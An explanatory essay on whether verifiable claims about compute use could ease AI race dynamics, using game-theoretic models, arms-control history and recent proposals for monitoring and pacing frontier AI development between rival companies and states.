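# Whether verifiable claims about compute use could ease AI race dynamics

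## AI races, compute and what it means to verify a claim

Companies and states are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence, and a competitor that slows down alone risks falling behind. Suppose two developers, A and B, would each limit the size of the models they train if they were sure the other would do the same. Neither can see into the other's data centres, so either could break a promise without being found out. Both therefore keep training larger models, although both would rather stop at the limit. Since about 2020, researchers have been working on tools that would let A and B check each other's use of computing power. Such tools might remove the reason for racing, but they might also change nothing or make the rivalry worse.

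### Race dynamics

The pressure on A and B is called race dynamics. Each develops AI faster, and with less care, because it expects the other to do so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how this happens between companies. Testing a system, studying its likely effects and holding back a release until it is safe all take money and time. If the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company can move faster by spending less on these things. That improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, but their products are riskier.

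Drug companies also gain from being early to market, but they do not usually let safety decline in this way. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability law and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. They thought these forces were weaker in AI, where buyers cannot easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

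The argument assumes that being first brings some advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that in many markets the latecomer does better, because it can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if AI is such a market, the pressure will be weaker. The argument still holds if the race has no finish line, because a contest merely to stay ahead produces the same temptation, especially when the leaders are close together. The stakes are different between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says major powers increasingly treat the most capable AI as a national security priority.

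### Why compute

Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the operations run on those chips. A model learns during training, when software passes large amounts of data through it and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question. Both consist of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

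The size of a training run is the total number of these operations. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ of them a second. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵. For comparison, a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had crossed that threshold by February 2024, when Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, so such thresholds become outdated quickly.

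A and B could also try to check other ingredients of AI development. Sastry and colleagues count three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute), plus the people who put them together. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can easily make another, and an inspector who finds no copy in one building has learned little about the next. People's skill is hard to measure. Compute is easier to check because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and each performs a finite, known number of operations per second.

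AI chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking and storage, so its owner needs a very large building and a power supply to match. Few firms can make the chips, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A verification system would therefore need the agreement of relatively few parties.

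Knowing where chips are reveals little about what they are doing. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and even a data centre in plain view gives little sign of which models run there. Heavy use is not suspicious in itself. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, since a popular model has to answer many users. If B sees that A's chips are busy, B therefore can't tell whether A is breaking the limit or running a successful product.

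### What counts as a verifiable claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined verifiable claims as statements that could turn out to be false and whose truth people can assess with evidence and argument. For A and B, a slightly narrower definition is useful, in which a verifiable claim is a statement about what a developer did that an outsider can test without taking the developer's word for it. The test need not give certainty. Brundage and colleagues distinguished their meaning from "formal verification" in computer science, which seeks mathematical proof, and accepted evidence that makes a claim likely or unlikely.

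A might make any of these claims to B:

- No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP took place this year.
- These chips only served users, and nobody trained a model on them.
- This training run used the agreed code and the agreed data.

All three claims are precise enough to be proven false, unlike a promise to act in line with society's interests, which Brundage and colleagues include among the claims that AI developers make. That promise is too vague for an inspector to know what to check.

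The claims cover different sets of chips. The claims about serving users and using agreed code concern declared compute, meaning chips whose existence and location A has disclosed to B. Both appear, in slightly different words, among the examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment. The claim that no large run took place covers every chip A owns or rents, including undeclared compute, meaning chips A has not disclosed. B needs some assurance about buildings it doesn't know about to believe that claim.

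A is the prover and B the verifier, in the terms of *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026). Under a mutual limit, they would take turns in these roles. Harack compares verification to a parent checking whether a child has brushed its teeth, which is easy because the parent can readily see the evidence. Rival states and companies hide their evidence for good reasons. A state fears that an inspector will find weak points in its industry or armed forces, and a company fears losing the ideas behind its lead. The verifier may have secrets too. If A knew exactly which tests B would run, A could prepare a system that passed them but defeated their purpose. Access that proves compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses, a problem the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the transparency-security trade-off.

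### Verification, transparency, monitoring, enforcement

People often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and much of the disagreement about AI races turns on keeping them apart.

Suppose A publishes a figure for the compute it used last quarter. This is transparency, which means making information about a developer's operations available. B may not believe the figure. If a meter on A's power supply sends B a reading every hour, that is monitoring, a steady collection of observations that can go on whether or not anyone has made a claim. Verification means comparing the readings with the published figure and judging whether the figure is true. Enforcement is what B does if the figure is false, such as imposing a penalty under a contract, complaining to a government, or going back to training without limits.

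Verification does not provide enforcement. Brundage and colleagues make this point about arms control, where no outside authority can compel a state to comply. Treaties help states coordinate and inspections help them see who is complying, but the states themselves must respond to a violation, whether through sanctions, by building the forbidden weapon too, or by force. Brundage and colleagues also wrote that being able to verify companies' claims would not be enough to ensure responsible development, because some important claims are hard to check and someone must still align developers' incentives with the public interest.

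The UN Scientific Advisory Board names three uses for verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and building confidence by letting parties demonstrate that they comply. Good instruments may be enough for detection, but deterrence also requires a response that the violator would want to avoid. Building confidence is worthwhile only if it would change what the parties do.

### Two games

We can analyze that last condition with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose A and B each choose either to restrain, by keeping to the limit, or to race. Each rival's payoff is C if both restrain, T if it alone races, R if both race, and S if it alone restrains. The outcome depends on how A and B rank these payoffs.

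In the prisoner's dilemma, T > C > R > S. The table uses the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains by racing whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

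In the assurance game, a rival prefers shared restraint (C) to racing ahead alone (T), but it prefers a race between both sides (R) to being the only one holding back (S). Swapping the two highest values in the prisoner's dilemma, T and C, produces this game.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

*Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967), an article about how much a society should save, compares the two situations. Sen's isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, while in his assurance problem people will do their part as long as the others do theirs. The assurance game has an older name, the stag hunt, after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag together if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, and the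 rest then go hungry.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players race. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, the assurance game has two, one in which both restrain and one in which both race. Two rivals who both prefer mutual restraint can therefore keep racing because neither can safely stop alone.

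Which of the two outcomes the players end up in depends on what they believe. Askell and colleagues treat trust as the probability, p, that one player assigns to the other's cooperation. With the values in the assurance table, A expects 4p + 1(1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better when p is above one half. If being left behind were much worse, say S = −5 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 87.5% confident that B would restrain. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by exactly 1 at every value of p, so A would still gain by racing even if it could see into all of B's data centres and confirm that B was restraining.

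So evidence about B can change A's choice in the assurance game, while in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change as well. Askell and colleagues call the assurance game the easier problem because any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve it, but not the reverse. They also admit that the payoff tables leave out a lot. Restraint comes in degrees, and A and B may disagree in good faith about whether one of them has defected.

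### From 2020 to the pacing proposals

Compute was at first a small part of the idea of verifiable claims about AI. Brundage and colleagues, publishing in April 2020, a year after a workshop in San Francisco, mostly had in mind claims that AI systems were safe, secure, fair and respectful of privacy. They sorted the means of checking such claims into institutions (outside audits, for instance), software and hardware. They also wanted developers to be able to tell whether competitors were following best practice or cutting corners to get ahead, and warned that a lack of verifiable claims could worsen a race to the bottom. But only one of their ten recommendations dealt with measuring compute, and it asked only for a detailed estimate of what a single project had used. In an appendix on arms control, they called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", but said it was unclear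 what hardware-based verification would look like.

By 2026 the aim had narrowed to pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed audited reports of how companies divide their compute, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) added a cap on the share that goes to making models more capable. Any leading developer could in theory slow down at any time, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) observed, but the industry's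 proposals depend on the other developers slowing down too.

There are three main views of what checking would do for A and B. Supporters hold that the rivals are in an assurance game, or could get into one, so reliable checks would give each the confidence to hold back and would keep restraint stable. Sceptics hold that rivals follow their interests with or without inspectors, so verification only records restraint they had already chosen. Others think checking can do harm because it may expose secrets and weaknesses, or give a rival a new reason to race by showing it how far behind it has fallen.

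## The case that checking each other makes mutual restraint stable

Supporters of verification make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The confidence argument is that A and B already prefer shared restraint to winning the race alone, and keep racing only because neither trusts the other. Inspections would reassure them. The deterrence argument is that each would break the limit if it expected to get away with it, and inspections would make breaking it too risky to be worthwhile.

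Public statements often don't show whether a government would hold back if its rival did. When an interviewer asked US vice president JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing the most advanced AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats this as an "assurance dilemma", in which rivals could reach an agreement that benefits both but neither knows whether the other will keep its word. But Vance's answer could have come from a government that would gladly stop alongside China or from one that would seize the lead if China stopped, and the two would need different things from verification.

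### Rivals who lack only confidence

With p again standing for A's confidence that B will restrain, A expects pC + (1 − p)S if it restrains and pT + (1 − p)R if it races. Restraint is at least as good when p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S), which rearranges to:

p ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S))

Here R − S is what A loses by restraining if B races, and C − T is what A gains by restraining if B also restrains.

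Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied this game to states choosing whether to disarm. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so two states that only want to keep what they have can still end up in an arms race. Jervis thought inspection could ease the dilemma when each side was ready to cooperate if it expected the other to. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of danger, but even a perfect system can't guarantee good behaviour later, because leaders change their minds and new leaders come to power.

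Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited (the payoff S) drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. In his example, the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe. The two sides disagreed about S, as do people in the debate about AI. A can hold back on fairly weak evidence that B is doing the same if it could make up a lost year, but it needs to be nearly certain if a year's lead would settle the contest.

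Better information is only one way to make restraint more attractive. Askell and colleagues list five changes that would make AI companies likelier to cooperate. More trust raises p itself, while a higher C, a higher S, a lower T or a lower R reduces the p that a company needs. They also point out that if one company visibly comes to trust another, the other has reason to trust it in return, and that distrust spreads in the same way. A modest amount of evidence could therefore have a large effect if it arrived early.

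Building trust also requires evidence about a rival's motives. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied how states that mistrust each other could use costly signals to build trust. In his approach, a state doesn't know whether its rival is benign, with the preferences of an assurance game, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is the probability that the rival is benign. This differs from p because a benign rival may race out of fear, and a hostile one may restrain itself for a while to win trust and exploit it later. An inspector can see what B's chips are doing, but can only infer B's motives from what B was willing to risk.

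Kydd's solution is for the rivals to cooperate first on something smaller. If the stakes in this first round are very low, a hostile rival will cooperate too, since it gives up little and may win trust it can exploit later. If the stakes are very high, even a benign rival will be afraid to cooperate. Somewhere in between, only a benign rival will take the risk, so cooperating shows that it is benign. Kydd used the argument to discuss how Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War.

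Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the idea on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. They paired the players at random, made each one benign or hostile, and told them the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second and final round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for defecting alone, $0.33 if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. By the formula above, a benign player should cooperate when p is at least one half.

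The players behaved roughly as Kydd's model predicts, but they cooperated much less. Pairs of benign players did best when the first round had intermediate stakes. When initial trust was low, however, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even at those stakes. This matters for verification because the players knew exactly what their partners had done in the first round, and many were still too unsure to cooperate. The players were students playing for a dollar or two, not governments, but Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. Real rivals may need evidence that raises p well above the threshold.

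Who sees the evidence may also matter. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) find that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. This is a reason to give A and B the same inspection results, so each knows what the other has been told.

### Are states already in an assurance game?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a mistake if two assumptions are true. Both assumptions are made by people who want the United States to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first.

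Their reasons concern the risks to the leading state. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before the project was finished. If the leader got past that danger, it would own a system capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces and might lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a controllable system would put overwhelming power in the hands of a few people, who could use it against their own country's democratic institutions.

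The argument holds only if all this is true of a state that races alone. If only a two-sided race were dangerous, R would be low, but T could still be higher than C, which would keep the game a prisoner's dilemma. A state racing alone would also be under less pressure than one in a close contest and could spend part of its lead on safety, so the risks to it must be large even after it has taken some care.

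Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation", because mutual restraint is so much better for both states than a mutual race. How imperfect it could be depends on the payoffs. As printed, their table gives 2 to a state that restrains itself alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did and verification unnecessary. That contradicts their own description of the game, so they have probably swapped the two values. If the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

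In another, much more demanding example, they imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The United States therefore races, because it puts the risk of disaster at 10% if it races and 20% if it holds back. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure of China's restraint. If it thought its own chance of losing control was 50%, it would need to be only 50% sure. How strong the evidence must be therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each state believes its own project is.

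Suppose the United States initially thinks there is a 50% chance that China is complying, and its inspectors would catch a violation nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, just above the 90% required for restraint in the demanding example. If the inspectors would catch only half of all violations, finding nothing would raise its confidence to 67%, well below what is required. In the game with the one-in-nine threshold, the United States would restrain without any inspection, because its initial 50% is already above the threshold.

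Other researchers reject the premise that states prefer shared restraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, with a state's security equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Each state therefore gains from any increase in its own capability, whatever its rival does. The paper justifies this model by treating defeat by a more capable opponent as an immediate risk and loss of control over AI as a future one. If governments share this view, better information about a rival's restraint will not persuade them to restrain themselves.

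They may also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did. It concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### Rivals who would cheat if they could

Cooperation looks hopeless in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Jervis noted that if the game is played indefinitely, each player would give up the power to defect provided the others did the same, and the situation starts to resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues explain that the threat of retaliation makes it less valuable to betray a partner today, and the promise of reciprocity makes it more valuable to cooperate. But players can retaliate only if they find out what their partners have done.

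Let d be the detection probability, the chance that A discovers B's breakout while a response can still matter. Suppose that A responds by racing too, so that both get R. If A doesn't notice in time, B gets T. By cheating while A restrains, B therefore expects dR + (1 − d)T. Keeping to the limit is at least as good when C ≥ dR + (1 − d)T, or:

d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The top of the fraction is B's gain from cheating successfully, and the bottom is the difference between succeeding and failing.

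If C = 4, T = 5, R = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is (5 − 4) / (5 − 2), or one third, so inspections can remove the temptation to cheat even if they miss more than half of all breakouts. If d is 0.5, a cheater expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, which is less than the 4 it gets by complying. The state that restrains alone now expects 1 instead of 0, because half the time it discovers the breakout and gets 2.

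The payoffs are now C = 4, T = 3.5, R = 2 and S = 1, which make this an assurance game. Putting them into the earlier formula gives the confidence A still needs.

| Detection probability d | Cheater expects | Lone restrainer expects | Confidence p needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | No value is enough |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.11 |

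At the threshold, cheating is only just unprofitable, so the agreement would collapse if A had any doubt that B would restrain itself. Above the threshold, A can be less sure of B, because detection reduces both what a cheater gains and what its victim loses. When d is 0.9, A should restrain itself even if it thinks B will probably race.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in every row. If B is certain to race, A gets 2 by racing and less than 2 by restraining, even with the best inspections in the table. The rivals could therefore build the whole inspection system and still race because each expected the other to. To stop, they have to change their expectations together. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which A credibly promises to restrain if B does. Jervis recommended breaking one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side risks little at every step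 and sees what the other has done before taking the next. For example, A and B could begin by limiting one data centre each for a month. By Kydd's reasoning, however, such a step would reveal almost nothing about either side's intentions if it required almost no sacrifice.

### What a response has to achieve

The deterrence argument assumes that A will respond to a breakout. In a prisoner's dilemma, A will do so without an outside enforcer because it prefers racing to being left behind (R is above S). The threat is weaker if both sides think a race would be disastrous. If R falls below S, the game becomes Chicken, in which each player would rather back down than have both race. B could then cheat, expecting A to accept second place. Askell and colleagues observe that in games like this more trust makes cooperation less attractive, because a player that expects the other to yield gains most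 by pressing ahead. To deter B, A would need a penalty other than racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats both verification and enforcement as central to making adversaries less likely to defect.

The formula also assumes that a cheater loses its whole advantage once the other side finds out. Suppose B keeps part of its lead and gets 3 after discovery, instead of the 2 in the example. The detection threshold then rises from one third to one half. If B still gets 4 or more, no inspection, however reliable, can deter it, because cheating is at least as good as complying even when B is caught. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse worry about an extreme case, a catastrophe that makes any later penalty pointless. They therefore favour chips that would block forbidden computations.

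A very large prize creates a similar difficulty. If T is 50 and the other payoffs stay the same, inspectors have to catch about 96% of breakouts. False alarms also raise the threshold. If inspectors wrongly accuse a complying state one time in five, and each false accusation restarts the race, compliance is worth 3.6 on average and the threshold in the original example rises from 0.33 to 0.47.

The rivals also have to find the inspections worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two governments with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, treats C − R as the most each will give up for verification. In the paper's example, this limit is 2. A state would refuse a system that made it lose more than this in money or secrets, even if the system would deter all cheating.

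### A model with numbers for AI

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, applied this kind of reasoning to an AI agreement between two powers that special hardware in the chips would help monitor. Each power can keep complying or secretly break the agreement. If one discovers the other's breach, it also leaves, which starts an unrestricted race.

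Aarne and Petrie set the value of mutual compliance at 1. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth U, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Let x be the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is worth U(1 − x)w, so neither side gains by breaking it as long as U(1 − x)w is below 1.

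Their main example uses U = 1.5 and x = 0.1. Compliance is then the better choice unless the first side to cheat has a chance of winning, w, above 74%. They thought monitoring could probably detect a breach soon enough to prevent such a lead, because the other side would quickly start racing too, keeping w closer to one half.

The values of U and x are both judgements. They estimated that U would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, and near 1 for a state content with its present position. They drew on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers for x. The median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and they assumed that an uncoordinated race would be riskier. The result depends heavily on U. If winning is worth 2, a cheater needs only a 56% chance of success, so even a small head start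 would be tempting. Raising the risk of catastrophe to one third would bring the required chance of success back to 75%.

In the model, monitoring could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. With their values for U and x, R is about 0.68 if each side has an equal chance of winning when both race from the start. If a secret breakout would give the cheater a 90% chance of winning, T is about 1.22 and S about 0.14, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If early detection cuts that chance to 60%, T falls to 0.81 and S rises to 0.54. The game is then an assurance game, in which A needs to be about 42% confident of B's restraint. If detection cuts the chance only to 70%, A needs to be 83% confident. At their limit of 74%, a state would comply only if it had no doubt about its rival's restraint.

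The appendix gives the wrong threshold for the risk of catastrophe, x, above which the agreement is stable however large the cheater's lead. It gives 1/U, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, the correction lowers the threshold from two thirds to one third, which makes the model more favourable to an agreement. For U = 4, it raises the threshold from one quarter to three quarters, which makes the model much less favourable.

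Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI, although they treat the two as equally bad in their model. If defeat by a rival were worth 0.3, for example, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%. They also admit that a cheater with a large lead could give up some of it to race more safely, which makes cheating more attractive than it is in the model.

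A country that is already ahead may not want to join. Aarne and Petrie say that joining could still make sense for a leader with an 80% chance of winning, given plausible values. With the values in their main example, the leader would not join, because the expected value of racing is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the value of the agreement. The leader would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, or if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement more valuable to it.

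Aarne and Petrie also compared agreements that only verify compliance with agreements in which the chips themselves enforce the rules. They thought verification alone would probably be more stable, although Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's preference for prevention suggests the opposite. If B breaks a verification-only agreement, A can start racing as soon as it finds out. If the chips enforce the rules and B secretly learns to disable the restrictions on its own, A's chips may stay restricted for some time while B's lead grows. The exception is a breakout that could bring victory or disaster within hours, before A could respond.

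Small violations would test any such agreement, because inspectors who find one secret data centre will wonder how many others there are. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught this way could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to win back trust, though they expect that to be difficult.

### Which argument has to be true

The confidence argument depends mainly on both rivals preferring shared restraint to racing alone, and on each believing that the other does too. If both conditions hold, inspections can be fairly modest. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a verification regime might only need to establish some initial trust, which would grow as states saw each other comply. They expect such an agreement to need little enforcement and consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology.

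The deterrence argument assumes less about the rivals' motives. It can hold even if both are tempted to cheat, as long as both prefer shared restraint to a shared race. But it holds only if each side can detect cheating in time and would really carry out its response, and if that response can take away the gains from cheating.

Katzke and Futerman write that verification leaves the payoffs unchanged, but then explain that neither state would defect because the other would see it and defect as well. The fear of being seen matters only to a state that is tempted to defect, and a state that truly preferred shared restraint would have no wish to defect even in secret.

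Superintelligence as they describe it would have opposite effects on the two arguments. If the winner would probably lose control of it, T is low and the confidence argument is strong. If the winner could control it and use it to dominate everyone else, T is enormous, and inspectors would have to catch nearly every breakout before the advantage became permanent. Governments that agree about how powerful the technology would be can therefore disagree about whether inspections would be enough.

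The rivals may also have different preferences, with A preferring shared restraint and B preferring to win. Yoder and Haynes note that mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this mixed game if there is no penalty for cheating. B has an incentive to claim that it only wants reassurance, and A may be unable to tell whether that is true. If A designs the inspections assuming B is sincere, they may be too weak to stop B from cheating. Inspections strong enough to deter a tempted B would also reassure A about a sincere one, but they would require both countries to reveal more.

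## The case that verification records what rivals do without changing it

Sceptics give three reasons why A and B might behave just as they would have without their inspection system, even if it works. A may catch B cheating and do nothing about it. The two may agree only to limits they never planned to exceed. Or the prize for winning may be so large that neither wants the race to stop, so they would have no agreement to verify.

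### Evidence that nobody acts on

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?", an article mainly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Most of the debate was about how to detect violations, and Iklé thought it neglected what would happen after one was found. Even near-certain detection won't stop a government from cheating if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the other side's reaction.

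Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered four possible consequences of a detected violation: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé doubted that governments would use them well. Iklé thought world opinion was weak because people soon forget. Sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. They would also be hard to sustain, since the injured government might have long-term policies that mattered more to it than answering a past evasion. International organisations could help keep up the will to punish, but a violator could exploit their weaknesses.

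Military restoration has a different flaw. If A only returns to the weapons programme it would have had without the agreement, B may conclude that it risks nothing by cheating and might come out ahead. Iklé summed up B's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He expected harsher measures to deter better, but they would also require the injured country to spend more on defence and risk fiercer military competition.

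Governments may also ignore violations to protect the agreement itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank critical of arms control, argues that leaders who expect negotiations to improve relations prioritize keeping the talks going. It says Washington is therefore usually reluctant to accuse violators and keeps complying with the agreement long after the other side has stopped.

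The detection threshold in the deterrence argument holds only if A always responds to a breakout it discovers. Let q be the chance that A responds to a breakout it has discovered. The chance that B meets a response is then d × q, and this product must reach the threshold, which was one third when C = 4, T = 5 and R = 2. If q is 0.3, B expects 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1 from cheating even when A discovers every breakout. That is more than the 4 B gets by complying, so better instruments can't deter B.

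A harsher response lowers the threshold. If B ends up with 0 instead of 2, the threshold falls to one fifth, and a q of 0.3 is enough as long as A discovers at least two thirds of breakouts. But a response that hurts B more may also hurt A more, which makes A less likely to carry it out.

Research on AI verification has mostly not addressed enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) places it outside its scope. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers detection but not the response to a detected violation, and lists this omission among its limitations. *Against racing to AGI* finds few concrete proposals for enforcement and offers severe economic sanctions as a starting point. These gaps don't show that enforcement is impossible, but a claim that inspections will deter cheating is incomplete until someone specifies what consequences a cheater would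 face.

Roberts points out that Iklé meant his title as a real question and proposed political, economic and military measures to answer it, although he was pessimistic about their chances. Opponents of arms control often quote the title as if the answer were "nothing". The best reply to Iklé's pessimism is that rivals can decide how to respond to cheating before it happens, when there is no particular culprit to protect or excuse.

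Trade law has moved toward enforcement that the accused country cannot block. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes how the GATT, the older world trade agreement, let either party to a dispute veto the findings and any retaliation. GATT members used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, the findings and the right to retaliate take effect unless all members agree to reject them, though the injured country still has to decide whether to retaliate.

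An AI agreement could also make violations easier to establish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the rules could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself. A could then act without first proving what was happening inside a closed building.

Withholding chips is a penalty short of military action. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that suppliers can withhold chips, unlike data and algorithms, so an agreement could tie verification to enforcement. Losing supply would hurt a country that depends on imported chips, but it would do much less to one that makes its own or has already lost access to the best chips through export controls. The chips that Aarne and Petrie discuss could block forbidden uses without any political decision, but there is a risk that they would restrict the honest side while a cheater escapes the restrictions.

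A would also need help with sanctions, including from countries that B's cheating may not threaten. Roberts found that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that East Asian states had shown little interest in doing the same with Iraq. Advance commitments are most valuable when they come from these less threatened countries, because A already has its own reasons to respond.

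Iklé therefore makes a strong case that inspections must be backed by a response. He doesn't show that A could do without inspections, because A can't respond to a project it doesn't know about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers how states might deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Such a system might arise without a treaty, but it could still depend on early agreements against secrecy, since states would otherwise suspect each other of hiding projects.

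### Promises that cost little to keep

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states usually keep their agreements even with little enforcement. These scholars blamed most violations on vague terms, lack of capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and recommended help and consultation over punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but objected to the conclusion, because states choose which agreements to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

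They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, and she can't tell that by counting mistakes.

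The depth of an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose states A and B agree never to train a model with more than ten times the compute of today's largest run. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the limit won't affect either of them for about 20 months. Inspectors could visit every data centre in that time and find perfect compliance, even though the agreement hadn't changed what either state did.

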